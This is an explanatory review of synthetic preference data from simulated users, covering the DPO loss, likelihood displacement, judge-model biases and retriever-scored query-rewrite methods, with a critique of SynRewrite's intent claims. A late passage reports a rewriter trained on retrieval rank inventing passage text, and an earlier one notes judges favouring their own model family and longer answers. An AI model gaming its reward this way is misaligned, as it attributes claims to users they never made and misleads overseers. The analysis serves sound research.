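# Synthetic preference data from simulated users: how the pipelines work and where they fail

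## Preference pairs and the steps of a simulation pipeline

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Developers train language models on large collections of these pairs to make the models' answers more helpful, safer or closer to what users want. At first, paid annotators read both responses and picked the better one. Language models now do much of this work, and in some pipelines they also simulate the user, writing the questions, corrections, replies or ratings that a person would otherwise write.

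### Why developers want pairs without human labels

The plainest reason to use synthetic preference labels is that they cost less than human ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision, puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from a frontier model at less than one cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for a GPT-4 label on a summarisation task, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. If both estimates are roughly right, the price gap has grown from about tenfold to about a hundredfold.

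Human labelling is also slow. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data, used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair and finished 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months. Its automatic stage curated tens of millions of pairs. But adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed set brought almost no improvement, and the paper attributes most of the project's gains to the couple of percent of the data that involved human effort. Buying labels from a vendor also takes time. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the early ones partly wasted on calibration.

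Multi-turn preference data is hard to collect on any budget because someone has to keep talking to the model in real time. Lambert considers it impractical unless the person who writes the prompts can also label the answers, but people who do both may favour answers that agree with them. *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) identifies the shortage of well-labelled dialogues as the main obstacle to training models that extract a user's preferences. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) cites the cost of collecting conversations by hand as one reason to simulate users.

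Companies with popular products have real conversations, but these contain personal information and rarely leave the company. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that OpenAI drew most of the prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from customers of its programming interface and removed prompts with identifying details. The survey found no comparable information for GPT-4. Researchers outside these companies have to recruit users or simulate them.

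Simulated preference data costs less than human data, but its errors are different. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has the reverse. Annotators' scattered mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs, but if a model labels the pairs with a consistent bias, the model trained on them will learn that bias.

### The models involved

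Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce target responses. The model being trained is called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy used for comparison, normally the policy as it was after SFT. Responses sampled from the policy are called on-policy.

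The next step is to rate the responses. A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical quality score. A judge model is a general language model prompted to rate or compare responses. For search tasks, a retriever, which ranks documents by relevance to a query, can rate the queries. A query scores high if the retriever ranks the right document near the top. The score margin is the difference between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response.

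A user simulator produces the user's messages, edits or ratings. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) traces the idea to rule-based systems from 2007, which gave the artificial user a goal and an agenda of pending actions. Current simulators are language models. A role-playing simulator is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user, whereas a fine-tuned simulator is trained further on messages from real users.

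### From a preference to a loss

To train on pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the probability of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

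Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Only the difference between the rewards matters.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model $r$ to the pairs and then searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

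The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are meaningless.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

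$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one, at the price of an extra term $-\log Z(x)$ that the policy cannot affect. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and the new distribution. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

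$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible text. The way round this is to solve for the reward. With $\ell^*(y)$ short for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the best policy makes a response likelier than the reference model does, the equation becomes

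$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\ell^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, and so its log-ratio $\ell_\theta$ in place of $\ell^*$, and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

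$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default. Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and −1 for the rejected one. The sigmoid's argument is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The implied probability that the chosen response wins is σ(0.3), about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69.

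Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The size of the push is proportional to one minus the implied probability, here about 0.43, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less effect on the update.

The derivation doesn't require a human labeller. The hidden reward $r^*$ is that of whoever or whatever produced the labels, so if a simulated user produced them, the policy moves towards what the simulated user rewards. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming Bradley-Terry. It treats chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and shows that the policy with the lowest loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is ten, so a response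 twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected would gain a factor of 1,024 before normalisation. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but the formula shows why a small, consistent bias in the labels is a concern.

Online reinforcement learning trains a policy on responses it has just generated. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) scores these responses with a reward model and limits the size of each update, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the average for a group sampled from the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of pairs doesn't score the policy's current responses, so it is simpler and takes less compute but provides no feedback on new mistakes.

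### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. If these change from +2 and −1 to −4 and −7, the difference is still 3 and the loss is still 0.55, even though the chosen response now has less than 2% of the probability it had under the reference model.

Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". They then tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from the model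 and marked refusals as better, but for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

They argue that when the model's hidden embeddings, its internal representations of text, are similar for the two responses, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. A score built on these embeddings predicted which pairs would cause displacement, while edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not. Shared wording alone is therefore a poor warning sign for simulated edits and rewrites, where the chosen and rejected responses often have most of their words in common. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate.

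In the first experiment, the probability of "Yes" rose even though "Yes" was in no pair. This also shows the limits of a theorem by Pan and colleagues, in which a response missing from the data keeps its probability from one training step to the next. In a real network, responses share parameters and their probabilities must sum to one, so changing the probability of some responses affects others. A weaker version of the theorem still holds and is useful: the loss has no term that moves probability towards a good answer absent from the pairs.

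It is less clear how much harm displacement does in ordinary training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on it, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses falling in Pythia-410M, a small open model. But Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where the probability can shift to an equally good paraphrase. A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, computed on the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline with such a term, but includes no run without it for comparison. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more than the term did.

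### Five steps from a context to a pair

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the making of alignment data into synthesising responses, evaluating them and turning the evaluations into a training signal. A pipeline that includes a simulated user is easier to follow as five steps.

1. Obtain a context: a question, a conversation so far or a writing task. It can come from real logs, a public dataset or a model. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, fine-tuned a model to write prompts from three keywords and generated 50,000 prompts per round.
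2. Generate candidates, either from the policy or from other models. Stronger models give better text, but Song warns that the policy then trains on responses it would seldom produce itself.
3. Simulate the user's part. The simulator rewrites the question, edits a draft, answers the assistant or says how satisfied it is.
4. Score the candidates with a retriever, a reward model or a judge model.
5. Select and filter. Many pipelines take the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates and drop pairs with a small score margin.

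The order of the steps can vary. A simulated user may speak before the candidates exist or react to them afterwards, and when the task is to rewrite a user's question, the simulated text is the candidate. Some pipelines also skip steps. *MUSIC* (2025) generates two conversations between a simulated user and a simulated assistant from the same opening, and instructs the assistant to answer worse in one of them. That conversation becomes the rejected one, so no scorer is needed.

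How a pipeline makes its chosen responses can matter more than how it ranks them. Dong and colleagues trained a second model to improve the policy's answers. They used the improved answers as chosen responses and the starting model's answers as rejected ones, and kept only pairs with a large score margin. After four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had gone from 6.6% to 34.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. Using the same scorer to pair the best and worst of five sampled answers raised the result to only 11.6%. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. However, the improver had learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 18,000 prompts, so some of the gain may have come from those answers.

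### Simulated text and simulated verdicts

A simulator can supply text (a rewrite, an edit, a reply) or a verdict (a rating or a choice between two responses), and the two can be separated. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), a study of recommendation dialogues, used Claude Sonnet 4 to play the user and built pairs from the conversations. It then relabelled the same pairs with a different reward, one for reducing uncertainty. Because the text stayed the same, any difference between the trained models came from the labels.

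Errors in simulated text change what a preference pair is about. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns of the "superuser", a simulator that knows more than the person it imitates, as language models generally do. Such a simulator might ask for a product by its exact name where a real customer could only describe it, and an assistant trained on the exchange would get no practice with vague requests. The preference label can be correct even if no real user would have had the conversation. Simulators that rely on role-playing prompts are more likely to make these errors, since *MUSE* (2026) reports recent findings that prompting alone does not give high fidelity. Those findings do not establish whether more realistic simulators lead to better assistants.

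A wrong verdict doesn't change the conversation, but it marks the worse response as better. Song lists three documented biases of judge models: they favour outputs from their own model family, longer responses, and whichever response comes first. The last is the easiest to correct, by asking the judge twice with the order swapped. Length and family bias are harder to spot because they look like a consistent opinion. A pipeline is directly exposed to family bias if it uses the same model family to write and judge the candidates.

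When the policy already orders a pair correctly, DPO gives that pair more weight if it is mislabelled than if it is labelled correctly. In the worked example, the correctly labelled pair had a weight of 0.43. Swapping the labels changes the sigmoid's argument to −0.3, which raises the loss to 0.85 and the weight to 0.57. The usefulness of a pair also depends on the model being trained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that pairs which help one model can harm another, so a dataset that worked for one policy may need filtering again for the next.

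## Query rewrites scored by a retriever

Suppose a user asks a search assistant what "Neighborhood Watch" is, learns that it is an episode of the television series *White Collar*, and then asks "which episode is it?" A retriever that receives only those four words has almost nothing to match. A query rewrite has to supply what the earlier turns made clear: the episode's title, the series name, and the fact that the user wants an episode number.

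*Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents this exchange as a test case. It comes from TopiOCQA, a dataset of about 3,900 conversations in which human annotators rewrote the follow-up questions. The annotator had copied this question unchanged, and the system that searched with the copy found no answer. GPT-4o rewrote it as "What number episode of the third season is 'Neighborhood Watch' in 'White Collar'?", and the system correctly answered that it was the thirteenth.

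Query rewriting is convenient for preference training because nobody has to read the candidates. The developer samples several rewrites of one question as the simulated user's text, runs each through a retriever, and marks the rewrite with the better results as chosen. Methods differ mainly in how they decide which results are better.

### Measuring a ranking

Datasets for this task usually mark one passage per question, called the gold passage, as containing the answer. Suppose a retriever ranks the gold passage first for one question, fourth for a second, and outside the top five for a third.

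- Recall@k is the share of questions whose gold passage appears among the top k results. Here Recall@3 is 1/3 and Recall@5 is 2/3.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the gold passage's rank. MRR@5 counts anything below fifth place as zero, so here it is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42.
- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG@k) also works when several passages are relevant to different degrees. With $\text{rel}_i$ for the relevance of the passage at rank $i$,

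$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}.$$

With a single gold passage, the best possible sum is 1, so the three questions score 1, 0.43 and 0, and the average nDCG@5 is 0.48. Papers often report these figures multiplied by 100.

All three depend on the retriever as well as on the query. BM25, the standard sparse retriever, matches words and gives rare ones more weight. Dense retrievers such as ANCE turn the query and the passages into vectors and find the passages nearest the query. The same rewrite can score well with one kind of retriever and badly with the other.

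### AdaQR: scoring a rewrite by the known answer

Gold passages are expensive to label because an annotator has to find the right passage in a collection that may hold tens of millions. *Adaptive Query Rewriting* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaQR, a method that instead uses the answer that follows the question in the recorded conversation. A rewrite is probably good if it retrieves passages that make this answer more likely. The procedure has six steps.

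1. Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 4,000 example rewrites, written by ChatGPT or GPT-4 for roughly a tenth of one dataset's training questions.
2. For each follow-up question in the target conversations, sample three rewrites from this model.
3. Search with each rewrite and keep the top five passages, $p_1$ to $p_5$.
4. Give a second language model the conversation history $H$, the user's original question $q$ and one of the passages, and compute the log-probability of the known answer $a$, which is $S_k = \log p(a \mid H, q, p_k)$.
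5. Average the five values, with weights $P(p_k \mid r)$ that come from a softmax over the retriever's scores for rewrite $r$:

$$e(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P(p_k \mid r)\, S_k.$$

6. Pair up rewrites whose scores differ by more than a threshold $\delta$, mark the higher one as chosen, and train the rewriter on the pairs with DPO.

In step 4 the answer model receives the user's original question, not the rewrite, so a rewrite can affect its score only through the passages it retrieves. This is a sensible control, but it means the score doesn't directly measure whether the rewrite preserves the meaning of the user's question.

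Zhang and colleagues call $e$ the marginal probability of the answer. A marginal probability would average the probabilities, but the formula averages their logarithms, so a useless passage lowers the score more. If two passages have weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the answer has probability 0.5 given the first and 0.01 given the second, the true marginal is about 0.40. The average of the logarithms is about −1.48, which corresponds to a probability of 0.23.

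The threshold $\delta$ removes pairs of rewrites whose scores are too close. If three rewrites score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.20, and $\delta$ is 0.1, as in the experiments, the first and second each form a pair with the third, with gaps of 0.42 and 0.35. The pair made up of the first and second is dropped because their gap is only 0.07. (Real scores are negative because they are averages of log-probabilities, but only the gaps matter.) Both remaining pairs reject the third rewrite, so the model learns to avoid it but not which of the two better rewrites to prefer. On a logarithmic scale, a gap of 0.1 makes the answer about 10.5% more likely, so the filter removes little more than near-ties.

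Ranking rewrites by the known answer worked about as well as ranking them by the gold passage's position. On TopiOCQA with the ANCE retriever, AdaQR raised a fine-tuned rewriter's MRR from 33.4 to 38.1, while the same training with gold-passage rankings raised it to 37.5. On QReCC, another conversational dataset, MRR with BM25 rose from 45.9 to 52.3 with AdaQR and to 51.9 with gold-passage rankings. AdaQR also helped a rewriter adapt to a new dataset. A model fine-tuned on QReCC rewrites scored 25.6 on TopiOCQA with ANCE, and training it on pairs made from TopiOCQA conversations raised that to 36.0.

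A fifth of the pairs provided much of the benefit, with a result of 51.2 on QReCC. Varying the number of passages from one to nine made little difference, with MRR on QReCC staying between 52.0 and 52.4.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which treats the passage that shares the most words with the answer as the gold passage. This worked on QReCC, where answers often copy the source, and it picked out the true gold passage 82% of the time. On TopiOCQA, where answers are worded more freely, it lowered MRR with ANCE from 33.4 to 29.0, which is worse than the rewriter scores with no preference training.

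### Four other scoring signals

The most direct signal is the rank of the gold passage. RetPO, a method by Yoon and colleagues that predates AdaQR, has GPT-4 write several rewrites of each training question and orders them by how high the retriever ranks the gold passage for each one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first learns to reproduce the best rewrite, then trains on preference pairs with DPO. Zhang and colleagues report that imitation alone gave an MRR of 19.0 on TopiOCQA with BM25, and that the preference stage raised it to 28.3. AdaQR reached only about 20 with the same retriever, but it started from far fewer example rewrites and needed no passage labels.

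RetPO's dependence on labels is a problem when conversations come from a new dataset that lacks them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *References Indeed Matter?*, trained their own version of RetPO on QReCC and tested it on TopiOCQA. With BM25, it reached an MRR of 23.2, compared with 29.2 when trained on TopiOCQA's own gold passages. Their alternative, DualReform, creates the missing labels. It searches with the recorded response and uses the top three passages as pseudo-references, in place of the gold passage, to rank the rewrites.

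Raw responses, like follow-up questions, make poor search queries because they leave out context. In a conversation about *The Incredible Hulk*, the user asks what other films the production company made, and the response is just "Iron Man, X-Men, Spider-Man". Kim and colleagues therefore apply the partly trained rewriter to the response as well, which adds the missing context (here, Marvel Studios), and search again. They repeat the cycle over three rounds. On TopiOCQA, the MRR of the pseudo-references, measured against the true gold passages, rose from 39.3 to 56.5, and the rewriter's MRR rose from 25.9 to 28.4.

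Even after the last round, a third of the questions had no gold passage among the top five pseudo-references. Yet DualReform reached 96.9–99.1% of the retrieval accuracy that training on real gold passages gave. One likely reason is that a preference pair only has to put two rewrites in the correct order. A passage on the right subject can often establish that order even if it doesn't contain the answer.

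Li and Zhou (2026), in *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*, train a model to expand stand-alone search queries. The model writes a passage of 60 to 100 words that answers the query, and the retriever searches with the query and the passage together. For each training query, the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 writes two such expansions, one with examples in its prompt and one without. The expansion with the higher nDCG@10 under BM25 becomes the chosen response if it leads by at least 0.01. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first learns to imitate both expansions and then to prefer the chosen ones.

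The preference stage raised nDCG@10 by 1.2 to 3.6 points over imitation alone on four benchmarks. Only the largest gain, on TREC DL21, was statistically significant in the paper's own tests. The paper's evidence on the margin is also weak. Margins of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all gave nDCG@10 above 0.65, with 0.01 slightly ahead, but the comparison used the 43 queries of TREC DL19, which were also test queries for the main results.

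A pipeline can also score each rewrite without any outside reference, by how well it agrees with the others. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search*, sample a batch of rewrites, retrieve 100 passages for each and generate a response to each. They then give each rewrite separate scores for its similarity in meaning to the other rewrites, the overlap of its passages with theirs, and the similarity of its response to theirs. The model trains on pairs made of the best and worst rewrite on each score, with a tag in the prompt that identifies the score. After training, the model writes one rewrite per tag, and the retriever searches with all three joined together.

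On TopiOCQA with ANCE, the combination reached an MRR of 41.4. When each type of rewrite was used alone, those guided by passage overlap scored lowest, at 37.3, compared with 37.7 for agreement between responses and 38.1 for agreement between rewrites. Cao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the passages. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that a signal closer to the retriever is necessarily better.

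If most of the samples take "it" to mean the wrong thing, scoring by agreement favors the misreading, and the one correct rewrite is likely to be labeled as rejected. The score for agreement between rewrites also includes a term that grows with length, which the paper describes as a penalty on queries that are too short. Training on that score produced the longest rewrites, so the model may have partly learned to write long queries.

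### Fixed pairs or online reinforcement learning

All these methods except DualReform, which repeats the cycle, collect their pairs once, before preference training begins. Even DualReform updates only the references and keeps a fixed set of candidate rewrites from ChatGPT. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConvSearch-R1* that this limits the rewriter, because it gets no score for new rewrites it might discover. If all three of AdaQR's samples for a question miss the useful passage, the rewriter can learn little from that question's pairs.

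ConvSearch-R1 uses online reinforcement learning instead. The model writes out some reasoning and then a rewrite. A short warm-up stage fine-tunes it on those of its own rewrites that ranked the gold passage first, so it needs no example rewrites from people or larger models. It then trains with GRPO, using the retriever to score its rewrites.

The reward falls with the gold passage's rank, from 2 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 10 and 0 at rank 100. A badly formatted output gets −0.1. Using MRR@3 as the reward would give zero to any rewrite that left the passage outside the top three, even one that moved it from rank 80 to rank 12. If every rewrite in a group scored zero, GRPO would have no differences to learn from. The graded reward can still distinguish between such rewrites, and it did better than the usual metrics in the paper's comparison.

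With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ConvSearch-R1 reached an MRR@3 of 51.4 on TopiOCQA using the ANCE retriever. The paper lists 38.1 for AdaQR and 30.0 for RetPO, both with 7-billion-parameter models. The lead was smaller on QReCC, where ConvSearch-R1 scored 49.7, AdaQR 43.4 and RetPO 44.0, and several older methods had higher Recall@100 on that dataset. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. On TopiOCQA, the model scored 19.2 untrained, 22.2 after the warm-up alone, and 49.2 after reinforcement learning without the warm-up.

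This is a good argument for online training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the fixed pairs. ConvSearch-R1 also differs from AdaQR in its base model, its written reasoning and its use of gold passages, and the main comparison includes no DPO run on the same 3-billion-parameter models. A fairer test would compare GRPO with DPO on pairs sampled once, using the same warmed-up model and reward for both.

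The gains are also partly specific to the training data. When Zhu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on QReCC and tested it on TopiOCQA, its MRR@3 with ANCE was 35.2, about 16 points below the model trained on TopiOCQA. The score was still well above RetPO's 23.2 in the same kind of test.

### SynRewrite: rewrites written with the answer in view

In the methods so far, the rewriter never receives the gold passage or the answer, although the scorer may use them. Zheng and colleagues created training data by asking GPT-4o to rewrite TopiOCQA's questions under two conditions. In one, it received only the conversation and the current question, much as a human annotator would. In the other, it also received the gold document and the correct answer.

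The table below compares the rewrites on the training set. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between a generated answer and the reference answer. Here, the model that writes the answer receives the gold document. The leakage rate is explained below.

| Query | MRR@5 | ROUGE-1 | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's original question | 9.2 | – | – |
| Human rewrite | 37.7 | 33.0 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4o, conversation only | 43.4 | 32.3 | 0.060 |
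| GPT-4o, with document and answer | 61.3 | 40.5 | 0.102 |

Length doesn't explain the differences. The human rewrites averaged 8.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) and both sets from GPT-4o 8.5.

The leakage rate is a rough measure of how much a rewrite borrows from the document and the answer. Let $N$ be the number of named entities in the rewrite (people, titles, places, numbers and so on), and let $K$ be the number of those that occur in the gold document or answer but not in the conversation history. Then

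$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{K}{N},$$

averaged over all rewrites, with zero for a rewrite that has no entities. GPT-4o's version of the episode question illustrates it. The title and the series come from the conversation, but "the third season" appears nowhere in the exchange as printed and presumably came from the document. Counting these as three entities gives a rate of one third.

The paper prints this formula with a different denominator, $M$, the number of entities in the rewrite that are absent from the history, and uses $K/N$ for a second, "pure" leakage rate. The two formulas seem to have been swapped. $M$ can't be larger than $N$, so $K/N$ can't exceed $K/M$, but the reported pure rate is the higher of the two for every method. The paper's verbal definitions also fit the formulas once they are switched back.

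The measure can both miss leakage and overcount it. It ignores ordinary words and phrases copied from the document, although these also bring a query closer to the passage. It can also count a name as leaked when the user has just introduced it in the current question, because the history includes only earlier turns. Some of the 5.8% for human rewrites may be of this kind, so it is hard to agree with the paper that this figure shows leakage is unavoidable.

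Even with a better measure, the 61.3 would be weak evidence of understanding, because GPT-4o's prompt included the document that the query was meant to retrieve. Copying any distinctive term from that document would raise its rank, whether or not GPT-4o had worked out what the user meant. Zheng and colleagues accept that this leakage makes the result unsurprising. The 43.4 is the fair score to compare with the human annotators' score. It is still 5.7 points higher, although answers generated from those rewrites matched the reference slightly less well.

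### What the trained rewriter gained

Zheng and colleagues trained SynRewrite, a Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters, to produce the document-informed rewrites from only the conversation and the current question, without seeing the answer. They then trained it on preferences, using feedback from the model that generates the final answers. On the test set, SynRewrite reached an MRR@5 of 56.3, compared with 53.9 for the human rewrites. Its leakage rate was 0.052, slightly below the human rate, so it hadn't simply learned to produce names from documents it had never read.

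Most of its advantage came from the fine-tuning data. The same Flan-T5 model scored 45.7 when fine-tuned on human rewrites and 54.1 when fine-tuned on the synthetic ones, which was enough to match the human rewrites themselves. The preference stage added another 2.2 points, about a fifth of the total improvement.

ConvGQR, an older rewriter that also generates a possible answer and appends it to the query, improved with the same change of training data. Its MRR@5 rose from 55.3 to 68.4 on TopiOCQA, but only from 32.2 to 34.5 on QReCC, which neither version had trained on. Some of what the model learns from the synthetic rewrites seems to carry over to other conversations, but much of it looks specific to how TopiOCQA's questions relate to its passages.

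The preference stage had a mixed effect on the final answers. In a test of the whole system, with the answering model working from retrieved passages, ROUGE-1 barely changed, from 29.9 after fine-tuning to 29.6 after the preference stage. Exact matches with the reference answer rose from 4.8% to 5.8%, or about 26 more questions out of 2,514.

### Do synthetic rewrites capture intent better than humans?

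Zheng and colleagues pose this question in their paper's title and answer yes. Their retrieval results support the narrower claim that synthetic rewrites can make better search queries.

SynRewrite's advantage over human rewrites seems to come mostly from finding better passages, which is a real benefit for anyone running a search system. The most telling evidence comes from giving the answering model the gold document along with the rewrite, so that only the wording of the question differed. ROUGE-1 was then 32.79 for SynRewrite and 32.78 for the human rewrites, whereas one would expect SynRewrite to score higher if it had expressed the user's question more accurately. It did produce more exact matches in this test, 5.4% against 4.7%, but that is a difference of about 16 questions. With retrieved passages instead of the gold document, its ROUGE-1 was 29.6, against 25.0 for human rewrites.

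The paper also reports that all three kinds of rewrite stay close to the original question, with cosine similarities of about 0.97 between their embeddings, and concludes from this that they preserve the user's intent. But the embeddings came from the same ANCE model that served as the retriever in the full-system test. The measure also places a rewrite with an MRR@5 of 61.3 very close to a question with an MRR@5 of 9.2, so it can't be very sensitive to the differences that matter. "Which episode is it?" and "which season is it?" would probably also have very similar embeddings, despite their different meanings.

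The human rewrites are also a weak baseline. Annotators were asked to make a question complete and unambiguous, which is a different task from predicting the words of a passage. On QReCC with BM25, Zhu and colleagues list human rewrites at an MRR@3 of 39.8, below most of the trained rewriters from recent years. Some human rewrites are also plainly wrong. One annotator in TopiOCQA took "their" to mean other animals when the user meant alpacas, and the annotator of the episode question left its references unresolved. GPT-4o may well make fewer such mistakes, but retrieval scores can't show that. Showing it would take people who know what the user meant, ideally the users themselves, choosing between rewrites without knowing who wrote them.

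### How a misstated question can still rank well

A passage usually answers more than one question. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a user in a conversation about the musician Cat Power asks when "the song" was released. The song is "Ruin", and the gold passage gives the release dates of both the single and its album, *Sun*. Suppose one rewrite asks about the single and another about the album. Both name the artist and a title that occurs in the passage, so the retriever could rank the passage first for both, and a score based on that rank would then treat them as equally good. AdaQR's score would not separate them either, because its answer model uses the original question. If the passage ranked slightly higher for the album rewrite, that rewrite could become the chosen response.

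SynRewrite's own output for the episode question, "Which episode is 'Neighborhood Watch' from?", shows a milder form of this. It omits the series and garbles the request, since "Neighborhood Watch" is the episode. The system still found the passage and gave the right answer. Another example from Cao and colleagues is about the outlaw Ned Kelly, who took refuge in a shoemaker's shop. The user asks "Did it say what happened in the shoemakers shop?" The dataset's human rewrite replaces "it" with "the Ned Kelly article", although the conversation mentions no article. The retriever ranked the gold passage 79th with this rewrite, and outside the top 100 with a version that added Kelly's name but no article. When all three of the model's rewrites were joined, including one with the imaginary article, the passage ranked 19th.

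Training directly on rank can push a rewriter further in this direction. Zhu and colleagues describe a QReCC question for which the model, late in training, resolved both of the user's references correctly but also invented passage text to fill in missing information. The gold passage then ranked first. This is a legitimate search technique, and Li and Zhou use it on purpose. But the query no longer faithfully represents what the user asked, so anyone who reuses it as simulated user text, or shows it to the user as "your question", would be attributing claims to the user that they never made.

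Overfitting to a single retriever is a separate risk, but the evidence on it is fairly reassuring. Li and Zhou built their pairs with BM25, then tested the trained models with a dense retriever, BGE. On TREC DL19, BGE achieved an nDCG@10 of 0.702 with the plain query and 0.668 with expansions from the untrained model. DPO without prior imitation recovered part of that loss, reaching 0.689, though with BM25 the same model had improved on the plain query by 12 points. Imitation followed by DPO reached 0.723 with BGE, and on TREC DL20 both trained versions beat the plain query.

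Adding text to queries seems to transfer poorly from one retriever to another. Extra words give BM25 more chances of a match, but they can worsen the results of a dense retriever that already represents the plain query well. A developer who scores pairs with one retriever can detect this with little extra work by testing on another, as Li and Zhou did. To catch rewrites that misstate the question, a person or a judge model has to compare the rewrite with the conversation, because both retrievers may return the right passage even when the question is wrong.

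## Simulated users who edit the model's drafts

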